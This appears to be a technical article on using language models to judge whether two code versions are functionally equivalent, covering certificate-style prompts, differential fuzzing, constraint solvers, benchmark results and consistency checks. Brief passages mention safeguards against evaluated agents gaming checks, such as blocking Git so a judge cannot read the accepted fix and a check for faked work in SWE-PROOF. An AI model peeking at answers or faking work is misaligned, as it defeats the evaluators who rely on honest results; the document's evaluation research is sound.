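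For code, the question must be more careful than "is this a renaming?". The one change in the buggy word counter, from `clean` to `text`, looks like a renaming on its own, but it is a bug because `text` already refers to something else. Changes can also cancel out. Swapping two parameters of a function breaks its callers unless the new version also swaps the arguments in every call. A judge that answers about each difference still needs to see the whole pair. A program can check whether a renaming is consistent.

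### Choosing what the judge sees

The shortest input for the judge is a diff alone, which usually includes only a few lines around each change. That isn't enough for the Django example, because the diff shows the call to `format` but not the definition that changes its meaning. Showing the whole file would help, since the definition is in the same file. For an imported function, the judge needs more files or a repository it can search.

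Ugare and Chandra compared these options on the 200 patches described earlier. An agent running Gemini 3 Pro had written the patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified, and the judge compared each one with the accepted fix.

| What the judge had | Accuracy with Sonnet 4.5 | Accuracy with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The issue and both patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| The same, plus the full text of the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
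| A repository to search | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| A repository to search and a template for its reasoning | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Even a single call did better than the tuned text-similarity cut-off, which scored 73%, but extra context alone added little. When Opus searched the repository, it took about 20 steps instead of one and judged one fewer patch correctly than when it read the changed files. The largest improvement came from the template, which made the judge use the code it had access to.

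When searching the repository, the judge could take up to 100 steps and read the tests. It still couldn't run the project's code, but it could run small scripts, for example to see how a regular expression behaves. Ugare and Chandra also disabled Git commands so that the judge couldn't read the commit history. Without this precaution, a judge may see the accepted fix and the developers' discussion of it.

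*Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) describes FEAGENT, a judge that leaves less of the search to the model. It uses a graph of the repository to choose where to compare the two versions, work out which code the comparison has to cover, and limit what it asks the model. Each claim of equivalence has to point to evidence in the program. This design could help keep a judge from stopping its search too early, a common problem even with the template.

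### Making the judge give evidence

The prompt in *Functional Entropy* allows only the answers "Equivalent" and "Not Equivalent" and forbids any explanation. That makes verdicts easy to count, but the output doesn't show why the judge got one wrong. Ugare and Chandra's standard prompt lets the judge explain itself freely before it answers yes or no. Their alternative is a template, called a certificate, with fields the judge has to fill in.

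The certificate starts with the definition of equivalence modulo tests and a list of the tests that count. The judge then states what each patch changes and what the tests check, as its premises. For each relevant test, it traces the code to predict whether the test passes with each patch, and compares the results. It may consider edge cases only if an existing test exercises them. To answer "not equivalent", it must give a counterexample, which is a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other, while an answer of "equivalent" requires an explanation of why no such test exists. The judge must then derive its conclusion from the definition.

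For the buggy word counter and a suite of two tests, a shortened certificate might look like this:

```text
Definition      Equivalent: every test has the same result for both versions.

Premises        Version 1 removes the tags, then counts the words.
                Version 2 counts the words with the tags still in place.

Test 1 gives both versions the input "<b>one</b> two" and expects the result 2. Version 1 counts "one" and "two", while Version 2 counts "<b>one</b>" and "two". Both return 2 and pass, so the comparison for this test is "same".

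Test 2 uses the input `"one <b> two"` and expects a result of 2. Version 1 counts `"one"` and `"two"`, so it returns 2 and passes. Version 2 also counts `"<b>"`, so it returns 3 and fails. The comparison for this test is therefore "different".

Counterexample  Test 2.
Conclusion      Not equivalent.
```

In the Django example, the certificate made the judge trace the call to `format`, and it found a definition at line 340 of the same file. Python uses a file's own definitions before its built-ins, so the call goes to Django's version. This version interprets the `d` in `"04d"` as the day of the month, but the integer 476 has no day, so Python raises an `AttributeError`. The judge concluded that the test for years before 1000 would fail with the first patch and pass with the second. Mistakes about built-in functions are also common in smaller programs. Sun and colleagues attributed 11 of the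 errors they analysed to misreadings of a language's constructs or built-ins.

Looking up one definition solved the Django case, but in other cases the judge has to notice what a patch leaves out. For another Django issue, one of two patches omitted a change to the code for user sessions. Using the certificate, the judge found that session tests existed and would fail, which it had missed with the standard prompt.

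Ugare and Chandra measured the effect on 170 deliberately hard pairs of patches, which different agents had written for the same bug in SWE-bench Verified. In the non-equivalent pairs, the patches looked alike by both a text-similarity score and a language model's rating, but only one fixed the bug. In the equivalent pairs, both patches passed all the tests. Opus 4.5 judged every pair once with each prompt.

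| | Standard prompt | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all pairs | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Accuracy on equivalent pairs (sensitivity) | 78.0% | 93.0% |
| Accuracy on different pairs (specificity) | 78.6% | 82.9% |
| Average number of steps | 10.1 | 28.2 |

These percentages fit a set of 100 equivalent and 70 non-equivalent pairs. On those counts, the certificate cut false differences from 22 to 7, but false equivalences only from 15 to 12. It raised Cohen's kappa from 0.56 to 0.77 and took 2.8 times as many steps. If the main aim of an evaluation is to avoid giving credit for broken code, the certificate would help much less than the overall accuracy suggests.

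On the 200 patches, using the certificate instead of the standard prompt raised the agent's accuracy by 7 points with Sonnet and 6 with Opus, and roughly doubled the number of steps it took. Sonnet with the certificate did better than Opus without it, so for these two models the instructions mattered more than the choice of model. Some of the 200 issues may have been in the models' training data, but that would affect both prompts.

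In both experiments, a pair was equivalent exactly when both patches worked. A judge could therefore reach the right verdict by looking for a test that either patch would fail, without comparing the patches in detail. The results don't show how well a judge would handle two broken patches, which may or may not be equivalent modulo tests, depending on which tests each one fails.

Ugare and Chandra found three main causes for the errors that Opus still made on the 200 patches with the certificate:

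- It assumed what a function does without tracing the code all the way through.
- It guessed the behaviour of an outside library from the names of its functions, because the library's source code wasn't available.
- It noticed a real difference but wrongly decided that no test would detect it.

Installing the libraries would help with the second problem. The first is harder to fix because the instructions already required a full trace. Ugare and Chandra's own error analysis contradicts their claim that with the certificate "the agent cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims". The template requires evidence, but no program checks whether what the judge writes is true. The researchers also scored only the final answers, so some correct verdicts may rest on faulty traces.

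A long trace can even make a wrong answer more convincing. Ugare and Chandra used a similar template for 15 questions about code in real repositories. One question was whether a check for an empty directory name was needed. Opus traced five functions, found a real case in which the name could be empty, and answered that the check was needed. It missed later code that already handled that case. Across the 15 questions, the template raised Opus's score from 78.3% to 87.0%, but Sonnet's only from 84.2% to 84.8%. Both models date from 2025, and the benefit may differ for newer ones.

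### Running the counterexample

The harness first has to read the judge's verdict correctly, which is easier when the verdict has a fixed format. Luo and colleagues' judge used an unexpected name for a field, so their harness recorded a quality score of zero even though the judge had marked every item as present. Their harness now rejects any verdict in the wrong format and requests a new one. Some evaluations also ask the judge about each pair several times and take the majority verdict.

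If the verdict is "different", the judge should supply an input and the result it expects from each version. For the buggy word counter, it might answer that the original returns 2 for `one <b> two` and the new version returns 3. A program can then run both versions on that input and compare the results. No one has to know the correct result, because only a difference matters. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) describes this as the main advantage of differential testing, which means running several implementations on the same inputs. Developers have long used it on compilers and database systems, where correct outputs are hard to specify.

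If the results differ, the verdict of "different" is confirmed, provided the input is valid and the standard counts that kind of difference. If they match, the judge's reason was wrong, but the versions may still differ on another input, so the harness shouldn't just change the verdict to "equivalent". It can send the result back to the judge and ask for another counterexample, or pass the pair to a person.

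Several systems have a model write test inputs, then run both versions of the code on them. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes one called ProbeGen, in which a single input that produces two different outputs is enough to show that two implementations are not equivalent. *BACE* (2026), a system for generating code, looks for new inputs when two candidate programs give the same results on every test so far. It shows a model some tests that both programs pass and asks for a script that generates inputs for edge cases where the programs are likely to differ. It then runs both programs on those inputs and keeps any that produce different results.

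Running counterexamples only helps with false differences, because a verdict of "equivalent" comes with no input to run. Of the 19 errors that remained on the 170 hard pairs, 12 were false equivalences, so this check could have corrected at most 7.

### Searching for differences with many inputs

To find false equivalences, an evaluation has to look for inputs that the judge's reasoning didn't cover. Differential fuzzing does this by running both versions on many automatically generated inputs. A fuzzer produces raw bytes, most of which wouldn't be valid inputs, so it needs a generator that turns them into, say, a sorted list and a number to search for. In *DIFUZZI* (2026), a language model writes the generator from the reference version and a few example inputs. The fuzzer then favours inputs that make the program run new parts of its code, and by default it stops after 1,000 distinct inputs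 or 60 seconds.

In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) used differential fuzzing to measure how often models change the behaviour of code they are supposed to refactor. They took 364 short Python programs and functions from three well-known collections and asked six models to make each one faster and, separately, simpler. The prompts told the models to return the code unchanged if they couldn't improve it safely. The researchers ran each result and its original on 1,000 inputs for whole programs and 2,000 for single functions, and counted any mismatch as a change in behaviour.

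The share of refactorings that changed behaviour ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. Most of these models are old, and current ones would probably do better. About 21% of the refactorings that changed behaviour still passed every test that came with the collection, and collections with more tests were no better at catching them. This result about tests depends less on the age of the models.

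| Collection | Average tests per problem | Refactorings that changed behaviour | Share of these that passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 3.0 | 25.3% | 21.7% |
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 22.1% | 20.7% |
| APPS | 21.2 | 32.1% | 22.4% |

Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the tests in APPS exercise the same paths through the code. If all the refactorings that survived fuzzing also pass the tests, about 7% of the refactorings that pass the tests behave differently from the original. These figures exclude the 830 of 4,368 refactorings that timed out or failed to compile. An evaluation of a coding model would have to count at least the ones that don't compile as failures.

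Fuzzing can miss differences too. If two versions differ on a share d of the inputs that the generator produces, the chance that m independent random inputs all miss the difference is

(1 − d)^m

The chance that 1,000 random inputs all miss a difference is about 1 in 23,000 if the difference affects 1% of inputs, 37% if it affects 0.1%, and 90% if it affects 0.01%. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) uses this formula to argue that a few hundred random tests are usually enough, because most real bugs affect a sizable share of inputs.

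Whether repeated runs find a bug depends on the input generator. The buggy word counter gives a wrong result only if tags stand alone between spaces, as in `one <b> two`. A generator that imitates realistic text by putting tags directly around words never produces such an input, so d is zero and no number of runs will find the bug. Favouring inputs that reach new code doesn't help, because every text runs the same lines of the word counter. A judge that reads the code can spot the problem at once. Steering the generator towards possible bugs the judge flags, as BACE does with its model, combines the strengths of both.

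Fuzzing must also use the evaluation's chosen standard. DIFUZZI treats two versions as matching on an input if they return the same output or if both fail. This rule would miss a change from `AttributeError` to `ValueError`, which counts as a difference under the observable-contract standard.

### Combining a solver with a model

For some small pieces of code, a constraint solver can check all inputs at once. The solver looks for values that satisfy a set of formulas. To compare two conditions, it searches for an input on which they give different results, and if it proves that none exists, the conditions are equivalent. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), which compares formal versions of laws, traces the approach to hardware design, where engineers use it to check that two chip designs implement the same function.

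*Lares* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model with the solver Z3 to check whether a compiled program still contains a known security flaw. The source code of the affected library is available from before and after the fix, but the program is available only in compiled form. Lares converts the compiled function into pseudocode, a rough version of source code. It also takes the changed lines from each source version and adds related lines, such as those that set the same variables. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then picks out the lines of pseudocode that correspond most closely to each version.

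In one of their examples, from the encryption library OpenSSL, the flawed version tests whether a version number is at least `0x303`, and the fixed version tests whether it is exactly `0x303`. The pseudocode instead contains `x ^ 771`, which looks like neither. But 771 is `0x303` in decimal, and `^` gives zero only if both numbers are the same, so the solver can work out that this is equivalent to the fixed version's test. If asked to compare the flawed and fixed tests, it could return `0x304` as a value on which they differ.

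Lares tries the solver first. If the solver can't match the formulas, for example because the change has no distinctive condition to compare, the language model looks at both candidate matches and decides which version fits better. A case costs about $0.20.

Li and colleagues tested Lares on 73 known vulnerabilities in four projects, which they compiled in different ways to produce 4,480 cases. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of functions called fixed that were fixed) with recall (the share of fixed functions recognised as fixed). In the main comparison, Lares had an average F1 of 0.77, and the best earlier tool had 0.68. The earlier tool did better on code compiled without optimisation, with 0.83 against 0.79 for Lares. Lares had an average precision of 0.72, so on average 28% of the functions it called fixed were still vulnerable. For anyone relying on the result, this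 mistake is more dangerous than failing to recognise a fix.

Lares gives the solver formulas from individual lines and replaces complicated expressions with placeholders such as `x1`. Two conditions can then match even though `x1` stands for a different quantity in each, so the solver doesn't prove that whole functions are equivalent.

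## How often the judge is right and what it misses

To measure how often a judge is right, researchers need pairs of programs whose correct verdict they already know. They create these pairs by editing a program, by using compiler tools, or by collecting independent solutions to the same problem. Each method makes some verdicts easier than others, so a judge's accuracy on one benchmark poorly predicts its accuracy on another.

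### Where the known answers come from

Editing existing code takes the least work of the ways to make test pairs. Maveli and colleagues built SeqCoBench by making one edit at a time to short Python functions. Oza and colleagues built CETBench by chaining up to five edits of seven kinds. They kept a harmless edit only if the program still passed all its tests, and a harmful one only if the program failed at least one. The two versions share most of their text, so the judge only has to find the edited lines and work out whether they change what the code does. This resembles checking a refactoring, but real bugs are more varied than seven kinds of edit. Some of the non-equivalent pairs in SeqCoBench are easier still, because they combine a function with an unrelated one.

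Compiler tools can change much more of the code, and it is still known whether the two versions do the same thing. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used them for half of its 2,400 pairs. In C programs, a tool found code that could never affect the result. Deleting that code gives an equivalent pair, while deleting code that does affect the result gives a non-equivalent one. For graphics processors (GPUs), a compiler wrote the same calculation in several ways, for instance by splitting its loops into blocks. The non-equivalent GPU pairs come from unrelated calculations, which makes them easy to recognise. For assembly code, the low-level instructions that a processor runs, a program called a superoptimizer searched for faster versions and formally proved that they were equivalent.

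The other half of EquiBench comes from programming contests, where many people submit solutions to the same problem. Two accepted solutions count as equivalent, and an accepted solution and a rejected one count as different. These programs often have little text in common, so matching lines won't help the judge much. But the prompt includes the problem description, so the judge can reach a verdict by checking each program against it separately, as in the patch experiments described earlier.

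### Results for models from 2023 to 2025

Maveli and colleagues tested eight open models from 2023 and 2024 on SeqCoBench. They measured average precision, which is 1 if a model ranks every equivalent pair above every non-equivalent one, and about 0.42 on this benchmark if it ranks them at random. Ranking the pairs by simple text-overlap scores gave between 0.48 and 0.55. Only CodeLlama-13B did clearly better, with 0.71.

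Researchers also fine-tuned models, training them further on examples of the task, and tested them on kinds of edit left out of that training. On these unfamiliar edits, one fine-tuned version of Llama2-7B scored between 62 and 96 out of 100 when the edit was harmless, but below 4 when it changed the code's behavior by altering an operator or a constant. The model seems to have learned to call all similar-looking code equivalent.

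Newer models score high on SeqCoBench. On a sample of 500 pairs, Sun and colleagues measured 97% accuracy for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, and 95% for the small open model GPT-OSS-20B.

Li, Wei and colleagues tested 17 models on EquiBench, a harder benchmark. The newest model was o3-mini, from January 2025. Guessing would be 50% accurate in every category.

| Type of pair | Average of 17 models | o3-mini | Best model |
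|---|---|---|---|
| Python, renamed variables | 76.4% | 88.2% | 91.5% (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Python, independent solutions | 67.3% | 84.2% | 84.2% (o3-mini) |
| Python, independent solutions with renamed variables | 67.0% | 83.2% | 83.2% (o3-mini) |
| Assembly, optimised | 65.8% | 84.5% | 84.5% (o3-mini) |
| GPU code, restructured | 52.4% | 59.0% | 62.3% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| C, deleted code | 47.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% (o3-mini) |
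| All pairs | 62.8% | 78.0% | 78.0% (o3-mini) |

On GPU code, the models were strongly biased towards answering "different". o3-mini recognised 90.5% of the different pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones, and its predecessor o1-mini recognised 99.0% and 2.5%. Mondal's *QuantumSemEval* found a similar bias among thirteen models that judged quantum programs.

This tendency doesn't prevent the judge from missing small bugs. Li, Wei and colleagues took a pair of GPU programs that o3-mini had correctly judged equivalent and removed an instruction that makes parallel threads wait for each other, so some threads could read data before others had finished writing it. o3-mini still judged the programs equivalent, and it identified the problem only after a hint about the missing instruction.

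### What simple edits do to accuracy

The CETBench results most relevant to refactoring come from pairs that began as two identical copies of a program. Before any edits, the models in the table below called at least 99% of these pairs equivalent. The table shows how often they were right after one to five edits, both for these pairs and for pairs that began as two different correct solutions. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.1 date from August and November 2025, and the other models are older.

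| Model | Identical copies, harmless edits | Identical copies, harmful edits | Two solutions, harmless edits | Two solutions, harmful edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 98.0% | 0.2% | 86.5% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 98.0% | 30.5% | 76.9% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 81.0% | 71.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 98.5% | 90.5% | 70.7% | 78.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.5% | 93.0% | 54.8% | 92.6% |

The small open models did much worse after the edits. Mistral's average over all types of pair fell from 76.3% to 56.6%, and Qwen's from 80.6% to 69.2%. The averages of the three GPT models rose by 1 to 5 points, partly because harmful edits turn equivalent pairs into different ones and these models are better at recognising differences.

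After the harmful edits, GPT-5.1's sensitivity stayed at 0.61 and its specificity rose from 0.88 to 0.93. Oza and colleagues nevertheless consider the GPT models brittle too, because their F1 scores for equivalent pairs fell (from 0.71 to 0.67 for GPT-5.1). But the edits halved the number of equivalent pairs, which lowers this score even if the judge makes each kind of error as often as before.

Some of GPT-5.1's correct answers were probably lucky. When an edit had broken one of the two solutions, it called the pair different 92.6% of the time, but it also called 45.2% of the unbroken pairs different. Oza and colleagues read models' explanations for correct verdicts on broken pairs and found that many cited the difference in algorithm and missed the bug.

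Fine-tuning on a mixture of edited and unedited pairs brought the small models close to GPT-4o's average of 86.4% on edited pairs. Qwen's average rose from 69.2% to 84.2% and Mistral's from 56.6% to 81.2%. However, Qwen mostly learned to spot the kinds of bug that the benchmark's edits add. Some pairs contained a rejected solution from the start, so they were different whatever the edits did. The fine-tuned Qwen recognised 85.3% of these pairs as different when an edit had added another bug, but only 39.4% when the only bug was the one in the original submission, down from 47.6% before fine-tuning.

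### Human-written programs in three languages

In August 2026, Sun and colleagues published PolyHuman, a set of 5,035 contest problems with human-written solutions in C++, Java and Python. For each problem and language, they randomly picked two accepted solutions and one rejected one. This gives 15 pairs per problem, 6 equivalent and 9 different. Nine of the 15 pairs compare programs written in different languages. A program that is correct but too slow counts as rejected, so a few pairs labeled "different" may be equivalent by the usual definition.

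Nine models each judged all 7,500 pairs for 500 of the problems. The prompt included the problem description and allowed only a yes or no answer. The table shows accuracies averaged over languages.

| Model | Same language, equivalent | Same language, different | Two languages, equivalent | Two languages, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 82% | 88% | 83% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62% | 93% | 63% | 90% |
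| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 55% | 67% | 57% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 69% | 49% | 70% | 40% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59% | 49% | 61% | 46% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 38% | 67% | 33% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 5% | 99% | 2% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 98% | 3% | 98% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 2% | 100% | 1% |

Llama-3.1-8B and CodeLlama-7B, like Mistral-7B, label nearly every pair "equivalent". CodeLlama-13B is biased towards "different", although it belongs to the same family as CodeLlama-7B. The best model, o4-mini, has a slight bias towards "different", while GPT-OSS-20B has a stronger one and rejects more than a third of the equivalent pairs.

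o4-mini was no less accurate when the two programs were in different languages. Whether they were written independently seems to matter more. o4-mini's accuracy was 91% on EquiBench pairs with renamed variables, 82% on EquiBench pairs of independent solutions, and 87% on PolyHuman's Python pairs.

### Harder problems and similar-looking code

PolyHuman divides the contest sites' difficulty ratings into seven levels. The harder the problem, the less o4-mini's answer depended on whether the programs were equivalent.

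| How often o4-mini answered "equivalent" | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent pairs | 83.0% | 54.2% |
| Different pairs | 5.5% | 33.3% |

With equal numbers of equivalent and non-equivalent pairs, the judge's accuracy would fall from 89% to 60%. On harder problems it rejected more sound code and also accepted more broken code, and on the hardest it judged a third of the broken programs equivalent. Greater caution alone can't explain this, because a more cautious judge would accept less broken code.

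False equivalences were also more common among longer programs, but longer programs tend to come from harder problems. To separate such influences, Sun and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 2,969 verdicts on same-language pairs, estimating how each factor changes the odds of an "equivalent" verdict while the others stay fixed. Length had no clear effect once they accounted for difficulty, the true answer, the language and similarity.

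Similarity still affected o4-mini's answers, with the odds of "equivalent" rising by 24% for each unit of CodeBLEU on the scale the regression used. Actual equivalence had a far larger effect, as the odds were about 43 times lower for a different pair than for an equivalent one. So o4-mini mostly responds to behaviour, but resemblance pushes it towards "equivalent". This bias is awkward for judging refactorings because a bug such as the one in the word counter can leave all but one word of the code unchanged.

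### What the judge overlooks

To find out why o4-mini makes mistakes, Sun and colleagues ran it three times on each of 900 pairs and selected the 81 it got wrong at least twice. Asking for step-by-step reasoning fixed nine. Another 17 had wrong or doubtful labels, which left 55 real errors to classify.

In 17 of the 55, o4-mini lacked knowledge it needed, usually about a language or its built-in functions. For example, both programs in one pair are supposed to determine whether a list can be sorted by swapping at most two of its numbers. One program calls `binarySearch`, which finds the position of a value in a sorted list. If the value occurs more than once, the function may return any of its positions. o4-mini assumed it would return a particular one, and so missed that the program might swap the wrong number.

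In another 11 cases, o4-mini recognised an algorithm and based its verdict on that alone. One pair concerned the smallest non-negative integer missing from a list (its MEX). Both programs build a list whose opening stretches have specified MEX values, but one chooses numbers with a priority queue and the other fills the gaps from a set. o4-mini decided that both used the same greedy strategy, taking the best available choice at each step, and called them equivalent without checking that they produce the same output.

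In the most common type of error, with 21 cases, the judge understood the general approach but missed a detail of how the code runs. In one pair, both programs look for prime factors, but only one divides the number by each factor it finds, which can change the result. Suppose a program looks for prime factors of 14 by trying every number up to the square root of 14, about 3.7. It finds only 2. If it also divides 14 by 2, it has 7 left over and can add that to the list. o4-mini overlooked the division and called the programs equivalent.

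In the remaining six cases, the judge compared the right property but analyzed it incorrectly. For example, it treated two position markers moving through a list in opposite directions as proof of a difference, because it got the rule behind the counting method wrong.

Sun and colleagues then gave the 81 pairs to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both models also missed 24 of the pairs, and both solved 19. Opus alone solved 17, most of them involving reasoning errors, and Gemini alone solved 12, half of them involving gaps in knowledge. Combining different models could therefore catch some errors, but not the ones they share.

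These results don't give an error rate for any of the three models. Opus missed 36 of the 72 pairs left after excluding the nine that o4-mini solved by reasoning step by step. If it judged the rest of the 900 pairs correctly, its error rate would be 4%. If it also got 5% of the rest wrong, its error rate would be about 9%. It's unclear which is closer because Opus wasn't tested on the rest. The results also don't show that Opus is a better judge than o4-mini. The researchers chose the pairs because o4-mini had failed on them, so an equally weak model would look better if it made different mistakes.

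### Newer models on real refactoring bugs

The strongest results come from short programs and models of early 2026. Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, collected 226 cases in which the automatic refactoring tools of three Java editors had broken a program. In 185 cases the new version no longer compiled, and in 41 it compiled but behaved differently. One of these began with code like this:

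```java
if (c)
    System.out.println(x[0]);
else
    System.out.println("ok");
```

The tool moved the whole statement into a new method `g` and replaced it with the call `g(c, x[0])`. If `c` is false and the array `x` is empty, the original prints "ok". The new version crashes because Java looks up `x[0]` before it enters `g`. Even experienced developers of the editor didn't understand the problem from the first bug report.

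The models had to determine whether the new version failed to compile or behaved differently. To get credit for detecting a change in behaviour, they also had to write a test that gave different results for the two versions. The table shows results from April 2026.

| Model | Compilation errors | Changes in behaviour | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 185 of 185 | 40 of 41 | 99.6% |
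| Gemma-4-31B | 178 of 185 | 40 of 41 | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 176 of 185 | 38 of 41 | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 174 of 185 | 38 of 41 | 93.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 144 of 185 | 38 of 41 | 80.5% |

Many of the errors counted here wouldn't matter in an evaluation that only needs a yes or no. Over five runs, GPT-5.4 made 66 errors in 1,130 verdicts. In 26 of them, or 2.3% of all verdicts, it called the broken version equivalent. In the other 40, it confused the two types of failure or wrote a test that didn't work. GPT-OSS-20B called 11% of the broken versions equivalent.

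GPT-5.4's result depends on its settings. In the main experiment, it used no extra reasoning and default settings that allowed some randomness in its answers. In a separate run with the temperature at 0, which removes most of this randomness, it called 15 of the 41 changes in behaviour equivalent. Gheyi and colleagues don't explain the difference. Researchers often set the temperature to 0 to make results reproducible, as Sun and colleagues did for every PolyHuman model that allowed it.

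The original programs have at most 28 lines. Some of the bug reports have been public since 2005, so models may have seen them in training. A compiler would catch all 185 compilation errors without a judge, including one in a program that GPT-5.4 judged compilable in all five runs.

Because every case is faulty, a judge that always reports a problem could score well. Gheyi and colleagues therefore also tested 50 correct refactorings of small programs. GPT-5.4, this time with medium reasoning, accepted 48 of them. With so few cases, its true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 87% to 99%. Both errors came from tests that used reflection, a Java feature that lets code inspect a program's internals, which the researchers' standard of equivalence didn't cover.

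Another difficulty with larger projects is that code outside the diff might depend on what changed. Gheyi and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the diffs of 44 refactorings from real projects and let it answer "unknown". It did so for 18 of them, usually for this reason. A judge that must answer yes or no would have to guess in such cases.

### Pairs that differ only in layout, names or order

SeqCoBench and EquiBench test renamed variables on their own. In EquiBench's renaming category, which also includes pairs that behave differently, the best of the 17 models was right 91.5% of the time. None of these benchmarks tests changes in layout or in the order of declarations on their own. Maveli and colleagues left out changes to layout and comments because these don't affect what the code does. For newer models, the closest test of cosmetic changes is CETBench's set of programs paired with harmlessly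 edited copies, where GPT-5-nano was right about 98.5% of the pairs and GPT-5.1 about 90.5%. Those edits include renaming variables and reordering statements, but also rewriting loops and conditions, so both models would probably do better on cosmetic changes alone. The newest models in any of these studies date from the first half of 2026. Models from late 2026 probably make fewer mistakes, but their error rates on this task are unknown.

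When nearly all the pairs are equivalent, even a low rate of false rejections can make many of the judge's "different" verdicts wrong. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 pairs whose differences look cosmetic, and 20 of them contain a real bug. At the rates measured on CETBench, GPT-5.1 would catch about 19 of the bugs but also reject about 93 equivalent pairs, so only one in six of its "different" verdicts would be right. GPT-5-nano would catch 18 bugs and reject 15 equivalent pairs, so just over half would be right. Normalising the code first would identify many of the equivalent pairs before they reached the judge.

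## Whether the verdict stays the same when nothing relevant changes

Accuracy figures such as o4-mini's on PolyHuman come from one verdict per pair. Sun and colleagues also gave o4-mini 900 PolyHuman pairs three times each, under identical settings. The three verdicts did not all agree on 162 of these pairs (18%). The code was the same each time, so at least one verdict on each of those pairs was wrong.

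Consistency checks can find errors even when nobody knows which pairs are equivalent. This makes them useful for a new evaluation, which usually starts without labelled pairs.

### Five checks that need no answer key

Correct verdicts must be consistent with one another in certain ways, whatever the code does. Each row of the table gives a check for one of these requirements.

| Property | What to do | Sign of an error |
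|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Put the same pair to the judge again in a fresh conversation | The verdict changes |
| Self-comparison | Show the judge two copies of one version | The verdict is "different" |
| Symmetry | Swap the two versions | The verdict changes |
| Transitivity | Compare three versions with each other | Two verdicts are "equivalent" and one is "different" |
| Invariance | Reformat or reorder one version without changing its behaviour | The verdict changes |

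The transitivity check uses three versions of the word counter, the original, the tidied one and the buggy one. Suppose the judge correctly calls the original and tidied versions equivalent, misses the bug when comparing the tidied version with the buggy one, but catches it when comparing the original with the buggy one. These verdicts contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong, though the check can't identify which. An evaluation that grades several models on the same task can run this check on the reference version and two models' answers.

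If a judge finds one version of the code equivalent to a second, and the second equivalent to a third, it should also find the first equivalent to the third, but only if the standard is precise. If the prompt accepts versions that "generally" give the same results, the first version may differ from the second in one rare case, and the second from the third in another. The first and third then differ in both cases, which may be too often to count as equivalent, so the judge can reasonably accept the first two pairs and reject the last.

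The swap needs neutral labels such as "version 1" and "version 2". If the labels are "original" and "refactored", swapping the code also gives the judge false information about its history. For the invariance check, a program should make the edits under cautious rules like those for normalising code. Otherwise an edit such as moving a definition could change the code's result, and a judge that correctly reported the change would fail the check.

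Oza and colleagues' benchmark includes two of these checks. The models they tested judged nearly all identical copies equivalent, so comparing a program with itself is easy for them. But harmless edits alone changed at least 8% of GPT-5.1's verdicts.

Inconsistent verdicts also put a lower limit on the error rate. When two runs disagree about a pair, exactly one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on a share d of the pairs, their average error rate is at least d/2. With three runs that don't all agree on a share d of the pairs, the limit is d/3, so o4-mini's 18% implies an average error rate of at least 6%. The true rate can be much higher, because the runs may also agree on a wrong verdict.

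### Repeating the question

Small models can be far less stable than o4-mini. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a benchmark of 5,352 pairs of answers to coding tasks, each with one right and one wrong answer. They asked each judge twice which answer was better, in separate conversations with the same settings. The judges were choosing the better answer rather than deciding whether two programs do the same thing, but repeating the question tests stability in either case. Qwen3-4B repeated its choice for 84% of the pairs on writing code, 91% on repairing code and 71% on writing unit tests. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B the figures were 59%, 66% and 50%, compared with the 50% expected if it had picked at random each time.

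That experiment used a temperature of 0.6. Setting it to 0 would make most repeats agree, but it wouldn't make the verdicts more accurate. In Gheyi and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 even missed more changes in behaviour at temperature 0. An evaluation that runs at temperature 0 depends more on the other four checks, because repeating the question will reveal little.

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of repeated verdicts on equivalence. It adds formal specifications and proofs to the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. In several experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 had to submit a Python patch together with an implementation that a proof checker had accepted. A judge then decided, by a majority of three independent votes, whether the two behaved the same way. It judged 4,987 submissions and rejected 24. Of the 14,961 votes, 87 were "no". These counts imply that all three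 votes agreed on between 98.7% and 99.6% of the submissions.

That is much higher than o4-mini's 82%, but the two judges were given very different pairs. Each of Ma and colleagues' submissions had already passed the proof checker, the hidden tests for the issue and a check for faked work, so almost all of them were probably equivalent. A judge that always voted "yes" would have agreed with itself 100% of the time.

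### Why high agreement can go with a low kappa

Suppose two runs of a judge each call 97% of 1,000 pairs equivalent, and they agree on 95% of the pairs.

| | Second run: equivalent | Second run: different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run: equivalent | 945 | 25 | 970 |
| First run: different | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

Two runs that gave their verdicts at random in these proportions would agree on 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.9418 of the pairs. Cohen's kappa is therefore

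κ = (0.95 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) ≈ 0.14

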